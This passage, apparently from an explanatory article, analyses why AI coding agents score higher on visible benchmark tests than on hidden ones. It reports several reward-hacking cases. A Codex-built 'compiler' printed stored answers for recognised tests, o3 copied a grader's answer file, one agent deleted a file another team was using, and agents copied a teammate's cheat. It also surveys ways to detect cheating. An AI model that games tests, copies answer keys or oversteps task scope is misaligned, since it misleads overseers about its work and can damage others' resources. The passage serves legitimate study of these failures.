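To find out what caused the gaps, Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and sorted them into four groups: genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare. Programs whose features did not work together were much more common, especially from weaker models.

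The most extreme exploit was a "compiler" that Codex produced in a run with AIDE. It recognised the visible test programs and, instead of compiling them, printed answers that the agent had stored, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the version with stored answers because it compared only the visible scores.

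The agent wrote the exploit, but AIDE discarded the better compiler by following a simple rule to pick the highest score, which required no intent.

### How much of the gap is cheating?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they write that the SQL database was not a deliberate hack. The agent had built working parts but failed to connect them. A human programmer who tested each feature separately could make the same mistake.

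Ordinary mistakes in single features would explain only a small part of a 45-point gap. If each feature works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs five features passes 90% of the time (0.98^5). Most of the gap must come from faults that the visible tests do not reveal, either because the features fail to share information or because the agent wrote code specifically to pass those tests.

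A third set of tests could separate these two causes. It would check single features, like the visible tests, but the agent would never see it. The gap would then have two parts:

gap = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combined)

The compiler with stored answers would fail nearly all the new tests, so its gap would fall almost entirely in the first part. The SQL database would probably pass most of them, so its gap would fall in the second part. Researchers could also have agents build the same programs from the specification without any visible tests. If the hidden scores stayed just as low, fitting to the visible tests could not be the cause.

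Even a large first part would not prove that an agent meant to cheat, since code can be too narrow by accident. Evidence of intent has to come from what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model that judges the solution, and a check for changes to the test files. The language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection little.

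Hidden tests also miss cheating that produces the right answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, therefore scores correctness and honesty separately. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log file. It found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. The output was correct, so there would have been no gap between the visible and hidden scores. There would also be no gap if an agent looked up the original source code in ProgramBench. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

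The cause of a failure matters less for functional equivalence, since a database that cannot group joined tables differs from the reference whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. But the cause does affect how the program will behave on other inputs: one with stored answers will fail on nearly everything new, while the SQL database will still handle simple queries. The cause also affects the remedy, because a more capable model may connect the features properly but may also be better at finding shortcuts.

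### A compiler that never saw the visible tests

Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Nicholas Carlini's team of agents had built at Anthropic. Those agents had not worked with SpecBench but had checked their compiler against the GCC torture suite, a large public collection of C programs. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points.

| C compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
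|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Codex, real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Carlini's compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Carlini's compiler is far better than Codex's real compiler but has a larger gap. A program that does not work at all can have a gap of zero. The hidden score is therefore the first number to check when judging equivalence.

Zhao and colleagues take the 14.5 points as evidence that reward hacking also occurs when people guide the development. But the compiler's builders never used the visible tests, so they could not have exploited them. Nearly all the failures were among the 61 hidden tests, out of 299, that check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Carlini's compiler accepted many of these programs. It passed more than 97% of the tests that combine features in valid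 programs.

This casts doubt on the claim that the hidden tests add no requirements. The 46 visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions, but they don't check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would pass all the visible tests and 238 of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 20 percentage points without any cheating or failure to combine features.

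Whether that gap is fair depends on the specification. If it requires the compiler to reject invalid programs, the tests only enforce a stated rule. Zhao and colleagues also defend tests of "implied use cases", which is a looser criterion. The C standard requires a compiler to report errors like these but allows it to produce a program anyway. A test that requires rejection may therefore be stricter than the standard. OpenAI found hidden tests with unstated requirements in SWE-Bench Pro, so it is worth checking every SpecBench task for them.

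The hidden tests can also be too easy. Of the 299 hidden tests for the compiler task, 150 come from the torture suite that Carlini's agents had used as their target. Their compiler passes that whole suite, so its overall score of 83.3% implies that it passed about 99 of the other 149 hidden tests, or 66%.

### How often agents cheat

Studies that look for cheating directly report very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to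 7.8%.

These rates are not directly comparable with SpecBench's gaps. A cheating rate of 0.8% counts runs, while a gap of 45 points counts failed tests, most of which probably involved no cheating. Gray Swan's scenarios also cover more than tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The models differ too, since SpecBench's results come from models from early 2026 or earlier.

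Instructions strongly affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. Agents in SpecBench have a similar incentive, because the search strategy rewards higher scores on the visible tests.

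Stronger models have smaller gaps on SpecBench, but this does not show that they cheat less. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, compared models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro under standard and stricter conditions. The scores differed by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and 20.7 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor attributes the differences to reward hacking, though it saw no similar increase among GPT models. Both results can hold because a stronger model is better at making features work together, which narrows SpecBench's gap, and may also be better at finding an existing solution to a public task.

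Cheating rates depend on what researchers count as cheating and what they can detect. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks a stated rule or goes beyond the permitted scope of the task. The institute uses a language model to review the record of each run, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. NIST uses a similar automated review and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but not missed cases.

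### Does training on tests teach cheating?

In the best-known comparison, Thaman tested two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had learned through reinforcement learning, exploited a weakness in the task in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from example answers. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four groups of tasks.

That is a 23-fold difference, but the two models differ in their whole later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against quoting that figure without the two rates and the task details, since the comparison covers a single family of models. Reinforcement learning does not by itself produce a high rate. Other models in Thaman's study had also gone through it, and the lowest rate among the 13 models was 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

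EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce the behaviour on purpose. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained models on them. Qwen models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for some. When the researchers instead trained models on examples of exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models transferred the behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

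Closing loopholes may be easier than training agents not to exploit them. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents solved as many tasks as before. Such changes would not have helped with the SQL database, because its agent had not exploited a loophole.
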